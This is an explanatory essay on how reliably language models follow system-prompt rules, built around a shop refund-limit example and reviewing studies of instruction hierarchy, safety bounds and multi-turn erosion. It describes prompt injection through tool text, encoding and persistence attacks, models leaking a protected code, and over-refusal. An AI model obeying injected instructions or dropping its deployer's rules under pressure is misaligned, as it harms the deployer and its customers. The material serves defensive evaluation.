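*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates bounds on the probability that a model will give a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. It treats the model's possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The algorithm explores the branches that look most likely to become harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Since it may miss some harmful answers, the sum is a proven lower bound.

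In one test, researchers asked Microsoft's Phi-4 model for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it contained certain words. At a temperature of 1, with the ten most likely tokens kept at each step, the lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of generated text found no harmful answers, which showed only, with 95 percent confidence, that the probability was below 26.4 percent. Getting at least an even chance of a harmful answer would take three attempts if the probability were 26.4 percent and about 30 trillion if it were at the lower bound. The softmax argument is consistent with both probabilities.

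Larger samples show that some of these probabilities are high enough to matter. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any special wording to get around the models' training, and compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
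|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A separate model judged which answers were harmful, so some of the increase may come from its mistakes. By the same formula, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63 percent of requests in 10,000 attempts. Even so, the five models have very different risks under repeated sampling, although all of them use softmax. For 82 percent of the requests, Olmo-3-7B gave no answer judged harmful in 10,000 attempts. For any one of those requests, the probability of an answer judged harmful is below about 0.04 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

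### Instructions and data in the same vectors

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue from what happens inside the model. They define a property called Semantic-Faithful Control, which concerns only certain decisions: whether to refuse, whether to authorise a tool call, which policy to apply and whether to write to memory. Let *C*(*s*, *u*) be the probabilities of these decisions when the system prompt is *s* and the customer's message is *u*. The model has the property if, for every system prompt *s* and any two messages *u* and *u*′ with the same meaning,

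*C*(*s*, *u*) = *C*(*s*, *u*′)

Pant and colleagues treat two messages as having the same meaning only if they differ in nothing but their encoding. For instance, one message might use look-alike characters, be written in base64 (a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols) or have a meaningless string added. A request for 80 dollars in plain English and the same request in base64 must therefore have exactly the same chance of producing a refund.

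One part of the proof concerns how well anyone could tell, from a vector inside the model, whether it came from the deployer's text or the customer's. Suppose both sources are equally likely. The best guess is whichever source produces that vector more often, and its error rate is

*P*(error) = (1 − TV) / 2

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of vectors. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. When TV is 0, the guess is no better than a coin toss. When TV is 0.98, the guess is still wrong 1 percent of the time. The error is zero only when TV is exactly 1.

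Pant and colleagues combine this with two other points. The first is that attention mixes the customer's text into the calculations that lead to control decisions, as it does in the refund assistant. The second is that a single request can be encoded in an unlimited number of ways, but training covers only a finite number of them, so correct behaviour on the training examples cannot guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which proposes a defence that adjusts a model's internal vectors, also states that it gives no worst-case guarantee, partly because safety data are finite and the range of possible outputs is vast.

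From these points Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared representation can guarantee their property. They exclude three kinds of architecture from the theorem:

- separate encoders for trusted instructions and untrusted content, which interact only through restricted interfaces
- attention with fixed types or masks that keep untrusted text out of control decisions
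- external policy engines, in which something outside the model decides on tool calls, routing or memory writes

The branch in `issue_refund` is an external policy engine, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### Whether the property matches the rule

The error formula requires some overlap between the two distributions. This is easy to show for a token's starting vector, because the word "refund" has the same vector whoever writes it. In later layers the vector also depends on position and context, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there. They support the assumption by measuring maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic for how far apart two distributions are, on Llama 3.1 8B. It rose from 0.61 at the first layer measured to 0.91 and fell back to 0.76 at the last. But distributions can be close together without overlapping. The role probes described earlier are better evidence that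 real models confuse one source with another.

A model also doesn't always need to know where text came from. If the shop's rule were "never refund more than 50 dollars", with no exceptions, a model could obey it without distinguishing the deployer from the customer. The source matters for the manager-approval exception, because a claim of approval should count only if it comes from a manager.

The proof's last step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. Those steps show that nobody can use a finite set of training examples to certify equal behaviour for all encodings. The last step is the claim that the equality fails for some pair of messages. But a model that refused every request with certainty would satisfy the equality for every pair, whatever examples its developers trained it on.

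More importantly for the shop, Semantic-Faithful Control is a different requirement from the refund rule. If writing a request in base64 raised the chance of an improper refund from one in a trillion to two in a trillion, the model would violate Semantic-Faithful Control, but the shop would almost certainly never lose money as a result. An assistant that paid every 80-dollar request, however it was encoded, would have the property and break the refund rule each time.

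In their own test, Pant and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B a system prompt for a financial service with strict rules on refusals, then tried five attack techniques. The attacks changed the length and wording of the replies, but both models refused the harmful requests every time. The researchers accept that these changes don't violate their property in the strict sense. For actual violations, they cite earlier work in which adding meaningless strings to harmful requests made several models comply instead of refusing.

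### Longer system prompts and longer attacks

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had already proved a result about system prompts that avoids some of these problems. They describe the model's probability distribution over text, *P*, as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

A prompt can increase the weight α of the bad component, even if α is tiny. Text that is more likely under *P*₋ than under *P*₊ increases the weight of *P*₋, just as evidence increases the probability of a hypothesis in Bayes' rule. If the two components differ by at least β per sentence, each sentence of a suitable attack multiplies the odds in favour of *P*₋ by about *e*^β. Suppose α is one in a billion and each sentence multiplies the odds by 1,000. After three sentences the two components are about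 equally likely, and after four the bad one is about 1,000 times as likely as the other.

Wolf and colleagues prove that the number of sentences sufficient for such an attack grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Training that makes bad behaviour a thousand times rarer would therefore add one sentence to the attack in this example. They also prove that, under some further assumptions, a system prompt that encourages good behaviour increases the sufficient number of sentences roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. A long enough attack would still exist for any system prompt the shop wrote, however long.

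In experiments on Llama 2 13B chat, the estimated values implied that an attack would need about three sentences to change the model's behaviour. The model's default system prompt delayed the change by about one more sentence.

The attack shifts the whole distribution towards the bad component, so bad outputs become the likely ones. Unlike the TRAP theorem, this result doesn't depend on unlikely tokens. Wolf and colleagues note that the attack therefore also works under greedy decoding and top-p sampling.

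Their premises are strong, however. The bad component has to behave badly after every possible prompt, and it has to remain distinguishable from the good one as the text gets longer. Nobody can extract these components from a real model, so the researchers replaced the bad component in their experiments with a version of the model they had trained to behave badly. Whether the refund assistant contains a component that pays improper refunds whatever the prompt is an empirical question. The theorem also applies only to the next sentence the model produces. Limiting the length of customers' messages might help, but the formula gives a length that is enough for an attack, and shorter attacks may exist.

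Other impossibility proofs have limits of this sort too, including *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), which covers only certain defences wrapped around a model.

### A failure rate that customers cannot change

Ordinary software doesn't have a failure rate of exactly zero either. A hardware fault that flips one bit of the stored limit can change it from 50 (0110010 in binary) to 114 (1110010), and the payment program will then allow an 80-dollar refund without approval. So a proof that the assistant's failure rate is above zero doesn't distinguish it from the payment program.

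The two differ in whether anyone can put a limit on the failure rate that holds for every message. Let *p*(*u*) be the probability of an improper refund after the customer sends message *u*. The shop needs a number *q*, small enough to accept, such that *p*(*u*) ≤ *q* for every *u*. For a correct branch that every refund passes through, *q* comes from hardware reliability. Engineers can estimate it without reading any conversations, and a customer can't raise it by rewording the message.

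For the system prompt, *p*(*u*) depends on the message, and an attacker will look for a message that raises it. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The rate measured for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another.

Researchers can already prove limits for individual prompts. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that a response satisfies a given check. Its program explores the most probable responses first and tracks how much probability it has not yet examined. Applying the program to a random sample of prompts also allows statistical statements about the collection the sample came from. In the collections tested, which wrapped the same requests in adversarial system prompts, at least 42 percent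 of the contexts were risky for every model and task, with 95 percent confidence. These statistical statements do not cover a customer who chooses messages to get the money, because those messages are not a random sample from a known collection.

None of these proofs shows that a useful limit is impossible in every model. Suppose someone proved from a model's weights that, for every message a customer could send, the score for declining exceeds the score for approving by more than 30. At a temperature of 1, the chance of approving at that token would be below about one in 10 trillion. With a million requests a day, the shop could expect less than one improper refund from that token in 29,000 years. Softmax would still give approval a positive probability, and the model could still violate Semantic-Faithful Control through tiny differences between encodings, but it would contain no bad component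 of the kind Wolf and colleagues assume.

Nazeri's and Wadhwa's methods cannot establish a limit like this, because each calculation starts from one particular prompt.

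## How often do models obey their system prompts?

Available methods cannot bound the failure rate for every message a customer might send, so a shop that relies on its system prompt has to go by measured adherence rates. These rates depend heavily on the test. A model may follow an instruction almost every time when no user objects, then drop it when a user asks for the opposite. The refund rule matters only in the second case, because a customer who wants 20 dollars back isn't asking for anything the rule forbids.

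### Early tests with conflicting instructions

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 100 everyday tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of contradictory formatting rules. One pair asked for at least 10 sentences or fewer than 5, and another for English only or French only. The researchers put one rule in the system message and the other in the user's message with the task, then swapped them, which made 1,200 test cases. They also wrote a longer, more realistic version of each case. A program checked which rule each answer obeyed.

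When the six models received only one rule, they followed it in 74.8 to 90.8 percent of cases. When the user contradicted the system message, they followed the system's rule in an average of 9.6 percent (Qwen) to 45.8 percent (GPT-4o mini) of answers. The larger GPT-4o averaged 40.8 percent. A model that always followed the same rule from each pair would have scored 50 percent, since each rule was in the system message half the time. All six averages were lower, so the models must often have followed the user's rule or neither rule.

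Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message raised the rate at which GPT-4o obeyed the system's rule on the short prompts from 47.0 to 63.8 percent, but raised Qwen's rate only from 10.1 to 11.8 percent. The models rarely mentioned that the system's rule and the user's rule contradicted each other. Llama 70B did so most often, in 20.3 percent of answers, and in those answers it still obeyed the user's rule more often than the system's.

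*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 3,538 examples covering formatting rules, language tasks, security and tool use. It compared three arrangements: all the instructions in a single user message, compatible instructions spread over several roles, and conflicting instructions spread over several roles. The scores below measure how well each model carried out the highest-ranked instruction.

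| Model | Single message | Several roles, no conflict | Several roles, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

Llama 3.1 70B scored highest on single messages and lowest when instructions conflicted, so a test without conflicts would have ranked these models misleadingly.

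One of the IHEval tasks resembles the refund rule. The system message required the model to grant access only to someone who entered the correct password, and users tried to trick it into replying "Access Granted" without one. GPT-4o scored 91.2 percent on this task and Llama 3.1 70B scored 24.4 percent.

Zhang and colleagues also added a paragraph to the system message telling the model to put the system message first, then the user's message, then the conversation history and tool results. This brought no noticeable improvement overall. Llama 3.1 70B's average when instructions conflicted rose from 14.0 to 17.1, while GPT-4o's score on the language tasks fell from 71.7 to 65.7.

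The tone of the instructions had more effect than a statement of their rank. On text-generation tasks such as translation, the average score when the system message and the user's message conflicted was 28.3 if both were mildly worded. Stricter wording in the system message raised it to 50.6, and stricter wording in the user's message lowered it to 10.4. A user could therefore make these models less likely to follow the system message just by being more insistent, whereas a program that reads a configuration file would treat a polite setting and an emphatic one identically.

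### More recent models

Newer models do much better on tests of this kind. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the AI security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. They wrote 2,323 scenarios with a conflict and 365 without one, and ran each five times on every configuration.

In some conflicts, the user asks for something that the system prompt forbids. In others, the user makes an ordinary request, such as summarising recent emails, but text returned by a tool contains an instruction to do something else. The average adherence rate was 84.6 percent when the conflict came from the user, compared with 96.6 percent in the same kind of scenario without a conflict. When the conflict came from a tool, the average was 69.6 percent, compared with 98.3 percent without one.

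The category closest to the refund rule contains 70 scenarios in which the model may use a tool, but only with permitted values. The table lists their results separately.

| Model | User contradicts system prompt (all rules) | Limits on tool values only | Tool text contradicts user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B (reasoning) | 95.6% | 97.7% | 93.0% |
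| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 95.7% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 92.7% | 98.3% | 61.2% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 90.6% | 71.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 91.4% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 76.6% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4% | 74.9% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 91.5% | 69.6% |

Grok 4.20 obeyed the system prompt nearly as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did, so a shop that looked only at the first column might pick it. But Grok followed the planted instruction in more than a third of the cases where a tool supplied it. If the refund assistant reads uploaded receipts through a tool, a customer could plant a claim of approval in a receipt.

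Adherence also depended on the kind of rule. Models obeyed an order not to use one named tool in 89.5 percent of cases on average, but obeyed an order not to use any tools in only 53.2 percent. When the conflict came from tool text, the models were better at refusing to disclose information (80.3 percent) than at keeping to the expected format or language of the reply (49.8 percent). The overall score gives each category equal weight, so a deployer who cares about only one rule will learn more from the score for the category containing it.

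The results are hard to compare directly with those from 2025. McCauley and colleagues' rules on format, wording and language resemble the rules in *Control Illusion*. The 32 configurations they tested obeyed these rules in 84.5 percent of conflicts with the user, while no model in *Control Illusion* averaged above 45.8 percent. Some of this difference may come from the scoring. In the newer benchmark, a model can pass a test of a prohibition by refusing to answer, whereas *Control Illusion* counted an answer as obedient only if it met the system prompt's rule and not the user's.

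### Stronger wording

McCauley and colleagues found a larger benefit from better wording than the IHEval results suggest. On 99 scenarios where the user directly asked the model to break a system rule, a plainly stated rule held in 78.3 percent of cases on average. A stronger version, with clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override it, held in 93.2 percent.

A third version also dictated the exact refusal the model should give, and the average dropped to 85.0 percent. A pass now required both obeying the original rule and giving the prescribed refusal, so the drop doesn't show that the models broke the original rule more often. The extra requirement lowered DeepSeek V3.1's score from 88.6 to 41.1 percent.

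Warnings about tool text helped some models far more than others. Without a warning, Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite had adherence rates of 31.0 and 31.6 percent. With a detailed warning about prompt injection, Grok's rate rose to 88.9 percent and Nova's to 35.2 percent. The shop therefore can't assume that wording that worked for another model will work for its own.

The models followed their system prompts slightly less often when requests were indirect. For example, if the system prompt forbids the word "example", a user can ask what "e.g." means instead of telling the model to say the word. Similarly, a customer of the shop might ask the assistant to "put things right" on an 80-dollar order without mentioning the limit. Average adherence was 83.1 percent for indirect requests and 85.8 percent for direct ones, but for Grok 4.20 the difference was 10 percentage points.

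### Where obedience breaks down

An adherence rate doesn't show why a model disobeyed. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, looked for the cause in the text that reasoning models write before they answer. They divide obedience into three stages. The model has to identify the relevant instructions, work out which of them still apply after higher-ranked instructions override lower-ranked ones, and then produce a response that follows the result. A failure at each stage would look like this in the refund assistant:

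- **Identification:** the reasoning never mentions the 50-dollar limit, and the assistant pays.
- **Conflict resolution:** the reasoning mentions the limit but decides that the customer's request takes priority.
- **Response realisation:** the reasoning concludes that the refund needs a manager's approval, and the assistant issues it anyway.

Identifying instructions can be hard because the same words can be data in one conversation and an instruction in another. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an assistant whose system prompt forbids sharing project details with outsiders. An outsider emails to ask when the next model will be released. If the user asked for a summary of new emails, the assistant only has to report the question. But if the user asked it to reply to new emails, the question becomes a request to disclose the date, which conflicts with the system prompt.

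The study used conflicts from IHEval, with 541 formatting examples and 1,860 security examples at each of three conversation lengths. A separate model read the reasoning behind each disobedient answer and assigned the failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. When the conflicting instructions directly followed one another, most of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's failures, on both formatting and security, were errors of conflict resolution. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's security failures were errors of response realisation.

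In one case of this last kind, the system prompt contained a secret access code and an instruction never to include it in a response. The user asked for pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) describing the system instructions. The model wrote in its reasoning that the answer must not contain the access code, but then included it in the pseudocode.

Kariyappa and Suh say they don't treat written reasoning as an infallible record of what the model computed. A model might write that a rule applies without that sentence having much influence on its answer. The distinction between the stages still matters in practice, because repeating the refund rule in the system prompt might help a model that overlooks it, but is less likely to help one that states the rule correctly and then issues the refund.

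Models are also better at spotting a conflict than at handling it. Kariyappa and Suh asked models only whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction. Of the 541 formatting conflicts, Gemma-4-31B-IT recognised 539, GPT-5.3 recognised 538 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised 531. When the researchers then had each model review its draft and rewrite it if it broke a rule, failures on formatting rules fell by 81 to 99 percent, depending on the model.

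The review is still a soft control because the same kind of model makes the judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often approved draft refusals that quoted the secret phrase. It also raised warnings on 13.9 percent of formatting requests that conflicted with nothing. The extra step increased Gemma's median response time by 48 percent.

### Caution and discrimination

Adherence tests like these mostly measure how often a model refuses requests it should refuse. An assistant that refused every refund would therefore get a perfect score, even though it would be useless to the shop. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) examined whether a system prompt makes a model better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or only more likely to refuse.

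They used signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to separate how well people detect something from how readily they report it. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses by mistake. The method calculates two numbers from these:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50 percent, about 1.28 for 90 percent and about −1.28 for 10 percent. *d*′ measures how well the model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, and is zero if it refuses both equally often. The criterion, *c*, measures the model's tendency not to refuse, so a lower *c* means more refusals of both safe and unsafe requests.

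For the shop, an improper refund request plays the part of an unsafe one. Suppose it tries two new system prompts, with these invented results:

| System prompt | Refuses improper requests | Refuses proper requests | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| First revision | 97% | 25% | 2.56 | −0.60 |
| Second revision | 97% | 3% | 3.76 | 0 |

Both revisions stop the same share of improper refunds. The first does so by making the assistant more suspicious of everyone, so it now refuses a quarter of customers with valid claims. The second makes the assistant better at telling valid claims from improper ones. The two revisions would score the same on a test containing only improper requests.

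Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts in eight families. Each family had a different priority:

- answering directly
- refusing harmful requests
- asking for clarification
- relying on evidence
- respecting the instruction hierarchy
- keeping outside text separate from instructions
- offering safe alternatives
- treating supplied text as material to analyse

Within each family, some prompts were vague ("Be safety-first when responding"), others gave explicit conditions, and others also included instructions for uncertain cases. The researchers tested 13 models while keeping the users' requests the same. Ten of the models, all with openly available weights, received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. Many of the safe requests sounded dangerous, so the test could detect models that refuse too readily.

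To compare the effects, Gupta and Tanwisuth used partial eta squared:

η² = SS(effect) / [SS(effect) + SS(error)]

Here SS(effect) is the variation that a factor explains, and SS(error) is the variation that no factor in the analysis explains. A value of 0 means the factor explains none of the variation, and a value of 1 means no variation is left unexplained.

| Factor | Effect on criterion (*c*) | Effect on discrimination (*d*′) |
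|---|---|---|
| Prompt family | .286 | .080 |
| Clarity of the prompt | .188 | .014 |
| Choice of model | .942 | .914 |

The system prompt mainly changed how willing the models were to refuse. All 13 refused more readily under the prompts about refusing harmful requests (average *c* of 0.302) than under the prompts about answering directly (0.553). For a model with a *d*′ of 2.4, close to the average, this difference would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74 to 82 percent and mistaken refusals of safe ones from about 4 to 7 percent.

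Clearer prompts also made the models refuse more, but had no statistically significant effect on discrimination. Prompt family had a small effect on discrimination. Surprisingly, prompts about answering directly gave a higher *d*′ (2.46) than prompts about relying on evidence (2.25). This may partly reflect the scoring, which counted only an outright refusal as catching an unsafe request and gave no credit for a clarifying question or a safe alternative.

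The models in these tests had already learned something about harmful requests in training, so a system prompt could add little to their judgement. The refund rule is different because no model could know about the shop's 50-dollar limit without being told. Stating the limit in the system prompt therefore has to help the assistant distinguish 30-dollar requests from 80-dollar ones. The study is more relevant when the shop makes an existing rule sterner. The assistant may then refuse more improper requests only because it refuses more requests of every kind, including valid ones for 30 dollars. The gains that McCauley and colleagues found from stronger wording could also come with more wrongful refusals, so the shop should count these before and after any such change.

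The newest models in the study, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each received only 28 to 30 requests in the refusal analysis because of the cost. Their *d*′ values were 3.14, 2.88 and 4.08, compared with 3.02 for the open model Gemma-4-31B and 0.98 for the weakest model tested. The sample is too small to rank the leading models. Only eight of the 28 requests that all 13 models received were unsafe, so a different answer to one of them would change the share of unsafe requests a model refused under a given prompt by 12.5 percentage points.

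The main finding doesn't depend on those three models. When Gupta and Tanwisuth left them out, the effect of prompt family was .360 on the criterion and .063 on discrimination. When they kept all 13 models but used only the 28 shared requests, the effects were .215 and .060.

Labelling errors are another source of uncertainty. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified the responses without seeing the requests. One person checked 105 responses from the three newest models and agreed with the final label for 72 of them. Agreement was good for refusals (18 of 21) but poor for safe alternatives (5 of 27). The study's results on refusals are therefore more reliable than its results on safe alternatives.

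### What a test without failures can show

Suppose the shop runs 300 test conversations in which a customer asks for more than 50 dollars without approval, and the assistant refuses every time. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

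This approximation is called the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 300 trials it gives 1 percent. If the assistant failed more often than that, more than 95 percent of tests this size would include at least one failure. The shop can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

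A limit of 1 percent is weak for a busy shop. If 20,000 customers make requests that the assistant should refuse, that limit still allows up to 200 improper refunds, as the table shows.

| Trials with no failures | Upper limit on failure rate | Improper refunds still possible in 20,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

The trials also have to be independent. GPT 5.4 obeyed the limits on tool values in all 70 of McCauley and colleagues' scenarios on all five runs. Counting these as 350 separate trials would give an upper limit of about 0.9 percent on its failure rate. But repeating a scenario reveals little about how the model handles other scenarios, and with 70 trials the limit is about 4 percent. Even that may be too low, because the scenarios came from shared templates and so resemble each other more than real customers' messages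 would.

McCauley and colleagues used a model to judge some of their results. They compared its judgments with human labels for 300 responses and found no disagreements. By the rule of three, its error rate on such responses is below about 1 percent. Its error rate on the whole benchmark could be different, because they chose equal numbers of responses from each grade on the judge's scale, and some grades are far more common in the benchmark.

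A small change in the inputs can make a measured failure rate wrong. McCauley and colleagues placed instructions in tool text in four ways. The simplest added the instruction to the end of the text. The most elaborate made it look as if the tool's output had already finished, summarised the genuine content, and asked the model to pause its task and do something else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted 95.8 percent of the simple versions and 86.7 percent of the elaborate ones. A deployer who tested only the simple version would have measured a failure rate of about 4 percent, but the elaborate version succeeded about three times as often.

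## Why does adherence fall in long and adversarial conversations?

The payment program compares an amount with `max_refund` in the same way on the thousandth request as on the first. The refund assistant has no such constancy. For every reply, the software sends the model the whole conversation again, and each time the conversation is longer. Most adherence tests use a single request, so they miss what happens later. In a long conversation, adherence can fall for at least four reasons:

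- More text competes with the rule.
- The model's own earlier lapses stay in the text it continues from.
- A user who has met with a refusal can keep asking.
- The software may replace older messages with a summary that leaves the rule out.

### More text and more rules

The shop's rule takes up about fifteen tokens, which is 1.5 percent of a 1,000-token conversation and 0.015 percent of a 100,000-token one. A model can still give those tokens a lot of attention weight, so their share of the conversation doesn't determine whether the model follows the rule, but in the longer conversation far more tokens compete for that weight.

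*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B in 240 conversations of four to eight turns. The user added, changed and withdrew formatting rules, such as a word limit, and sometimes asked about something unrelated before returning to the task. Code checked every reply. The model followed 88.7 percent of the active rules at the first turn, and the rate fell at every later turn, to 65.3 percent at the eighth.

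As these conversations grew longer, they often also had more rules in force, and the old versions of changed rules were still in the text. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested seven newer models with only one lasting rule per conversation. The rule was followed by related requests that never repeated it, and then by a request that tested it. The average pass rate was 90.9 percent at turn 3 and 90.0 percent at turn 12. DeepSeek-v4-Flash passed every time, while Gemini-3.1-Pro dropped from 64 to 54 percent. A reply passed only if it also answered the current request, so some failures were unrelated to the rule. For most of these models, a dozen turns of ordinary conversation did little to reduce adherence to a single rule.

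The evidence on longer conversations is mixed. In a pilot with 40 scenarios, GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 96 percent at turn 12 to 82.5 percent at turn 50, and Gemini's fell from 54 to 32.5 percent. A second test excluded Gemini and used rules about numbers, formats and logic. The other six models complied in 94.4 percent of replies at turn 12, 95.8 percent at turn 30 and 90.3 percent at turn 50. There were 72 replies at each depth, so the difference between turns 12 and 50 is three replies. GPT-5.4 scored the same at both turns.

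### Rules that a model can repeat but does not apply

One of Zhu and Yuan's examples resembles the refund rule. At turn 9, GPT-5.4 was told never to recommend a product priced above 50 dollars. At turn 17, it recommended Sony headphones and gave their price, 349 dollars, in the same sentence. Price ceilings and similar numerical conditions accounted for 63 percent of the failures on logical rules, and five of the seven models made this kind of mistake.

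Zhu and Yuan tested whether the models had lost the rule by copying each failed conversation up to the point of failure and asking the model to list its instructions. In 70 of 79 cases (88.6 percent), the model stated the rule it had just broken. Without Gemini, which produced 47 of the 79 failures, the share was still 84.4 percent. Kariyappa and Suh found something similar in single requests, where a model's reasoning stated a rule correctly and its answer then violated it. Asking a shop's assistant "What is your refund limit?" therefore reveals little about what it will do with the next request.

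The exact share is less certain than it looks. In a smaller check of ten replies per model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 restated the rule only once and Gemini never did. In at least one case, Claude obeyed the rule but refused to state it. How often a model seems to remember a rule may therefore depend on how the researchers ask.

Even if models can recall rules that they fail to apply, having a model write out its current rules before each reply can reduce adherence. When Varshney and Yadav tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, the model obeyed 58.7 percent of the rules in force, down from 79.3 percent without the list, and the share of conversations with no mistake fell from 27.5 to 8.8 percent. Its lists were exactly right in only 0.3 percent of turns. The model left out rules, mixed up different kinds of rule and invented others from the content of the task.

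### Training a model to track its rules

Varshney and Yadav then trained the model to keep the list correctly. They first trained it on examples of correct lists and replies that obeyed them. Then the model wrote its own lists and replies for new conversations, and they trained it on the turns where the list was exactly right and the reply obeyed it.

The trained model wrote an exactly correct list in 92 percent of turns in conversations like those it had trained on. But it followed withdrawn rules nearly twice as often as before training. For instance, it might keep avoiding commas after the user had allowed them again. The training had shown it only correct replies, so it had not learned which replies to avoid.

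A third stage supplied that information by training the model to prefer correct replies over replies to the same conversation that followed a withdrawn rule. The table gives results for 300 conversations that included types of rule absent from training. In the last row, code gave the untrained model a perfectly accurate list of current rules at every turn.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Rules in force obeyed | Withdrawn rules still followed | Conversations with no mistake |
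|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.9% | 13.0% | 29.0% |
| After two stages | 85.3% | 24.6% | 32.7% |
| After three stages | 83.4% | 9.4% | 37.0% |
| Untrained, with an accurate list from code | 87.7% | 14.8% | 39.0% |

After the full training, 63 percent of conversations still contained a mistake. Training raised obedience by 4 to 9 percentage points across the turns, but obedience still fell from one turn to the next. Training also reduced the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction in IFEval, a standard test of single requests, from 72.5 to 66.0 percent. The study covers formatting rules and models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and larger models may perform better to begin with.

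### A user who keeps asking

The users in those two studies weren't trying to get around the rules. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured what happens when a user keeps pursuing a request that a model should refuse. It used two such requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for dangerous information about weapons. A separate classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

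Depth counts messages from both sides, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. The table shows the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

| Model and request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
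| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the drop came early. All six rates fell by 39 to 57 percentage points by the sixth reply, and by another 16 to 23 points over the next 45. A test that stopped after the first reply would have rated most of these models as almost perfectly safe.

The conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, so the model computed each later reply from text that included its earlier lapses. If the refund assistant has already given an improper 80-dollar refund, the conversation shows an assistant that gives such refunds, and a model trained to continue text may keep giving them. One of Salmani and Lewis's results fits this explanation. After about depth 30 to 40, the classifier labelled around half or more of the user's messages as safe, yet the model's replies kept getting less safe. If only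 the latest message mattered, the replies should have improved.

A user can still pursue a harmful request with a mild follow-up question, so this result doesn't settle the cause. The number of turns, the user's persistence and the model's own lapses all increased together, and Salmani and Lewis say they did not isolate the effect of any one. The percentages also depend on a single classifier, two requests and three fairly small models, and they concern refusals learned in training rather than a limit set in a prompt. The results can't be used to predict the refund assistant's failure rate, but they do show that a good first reply is weak evidence that the fiftieth will also be good.

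### When a summary leaves out the rule

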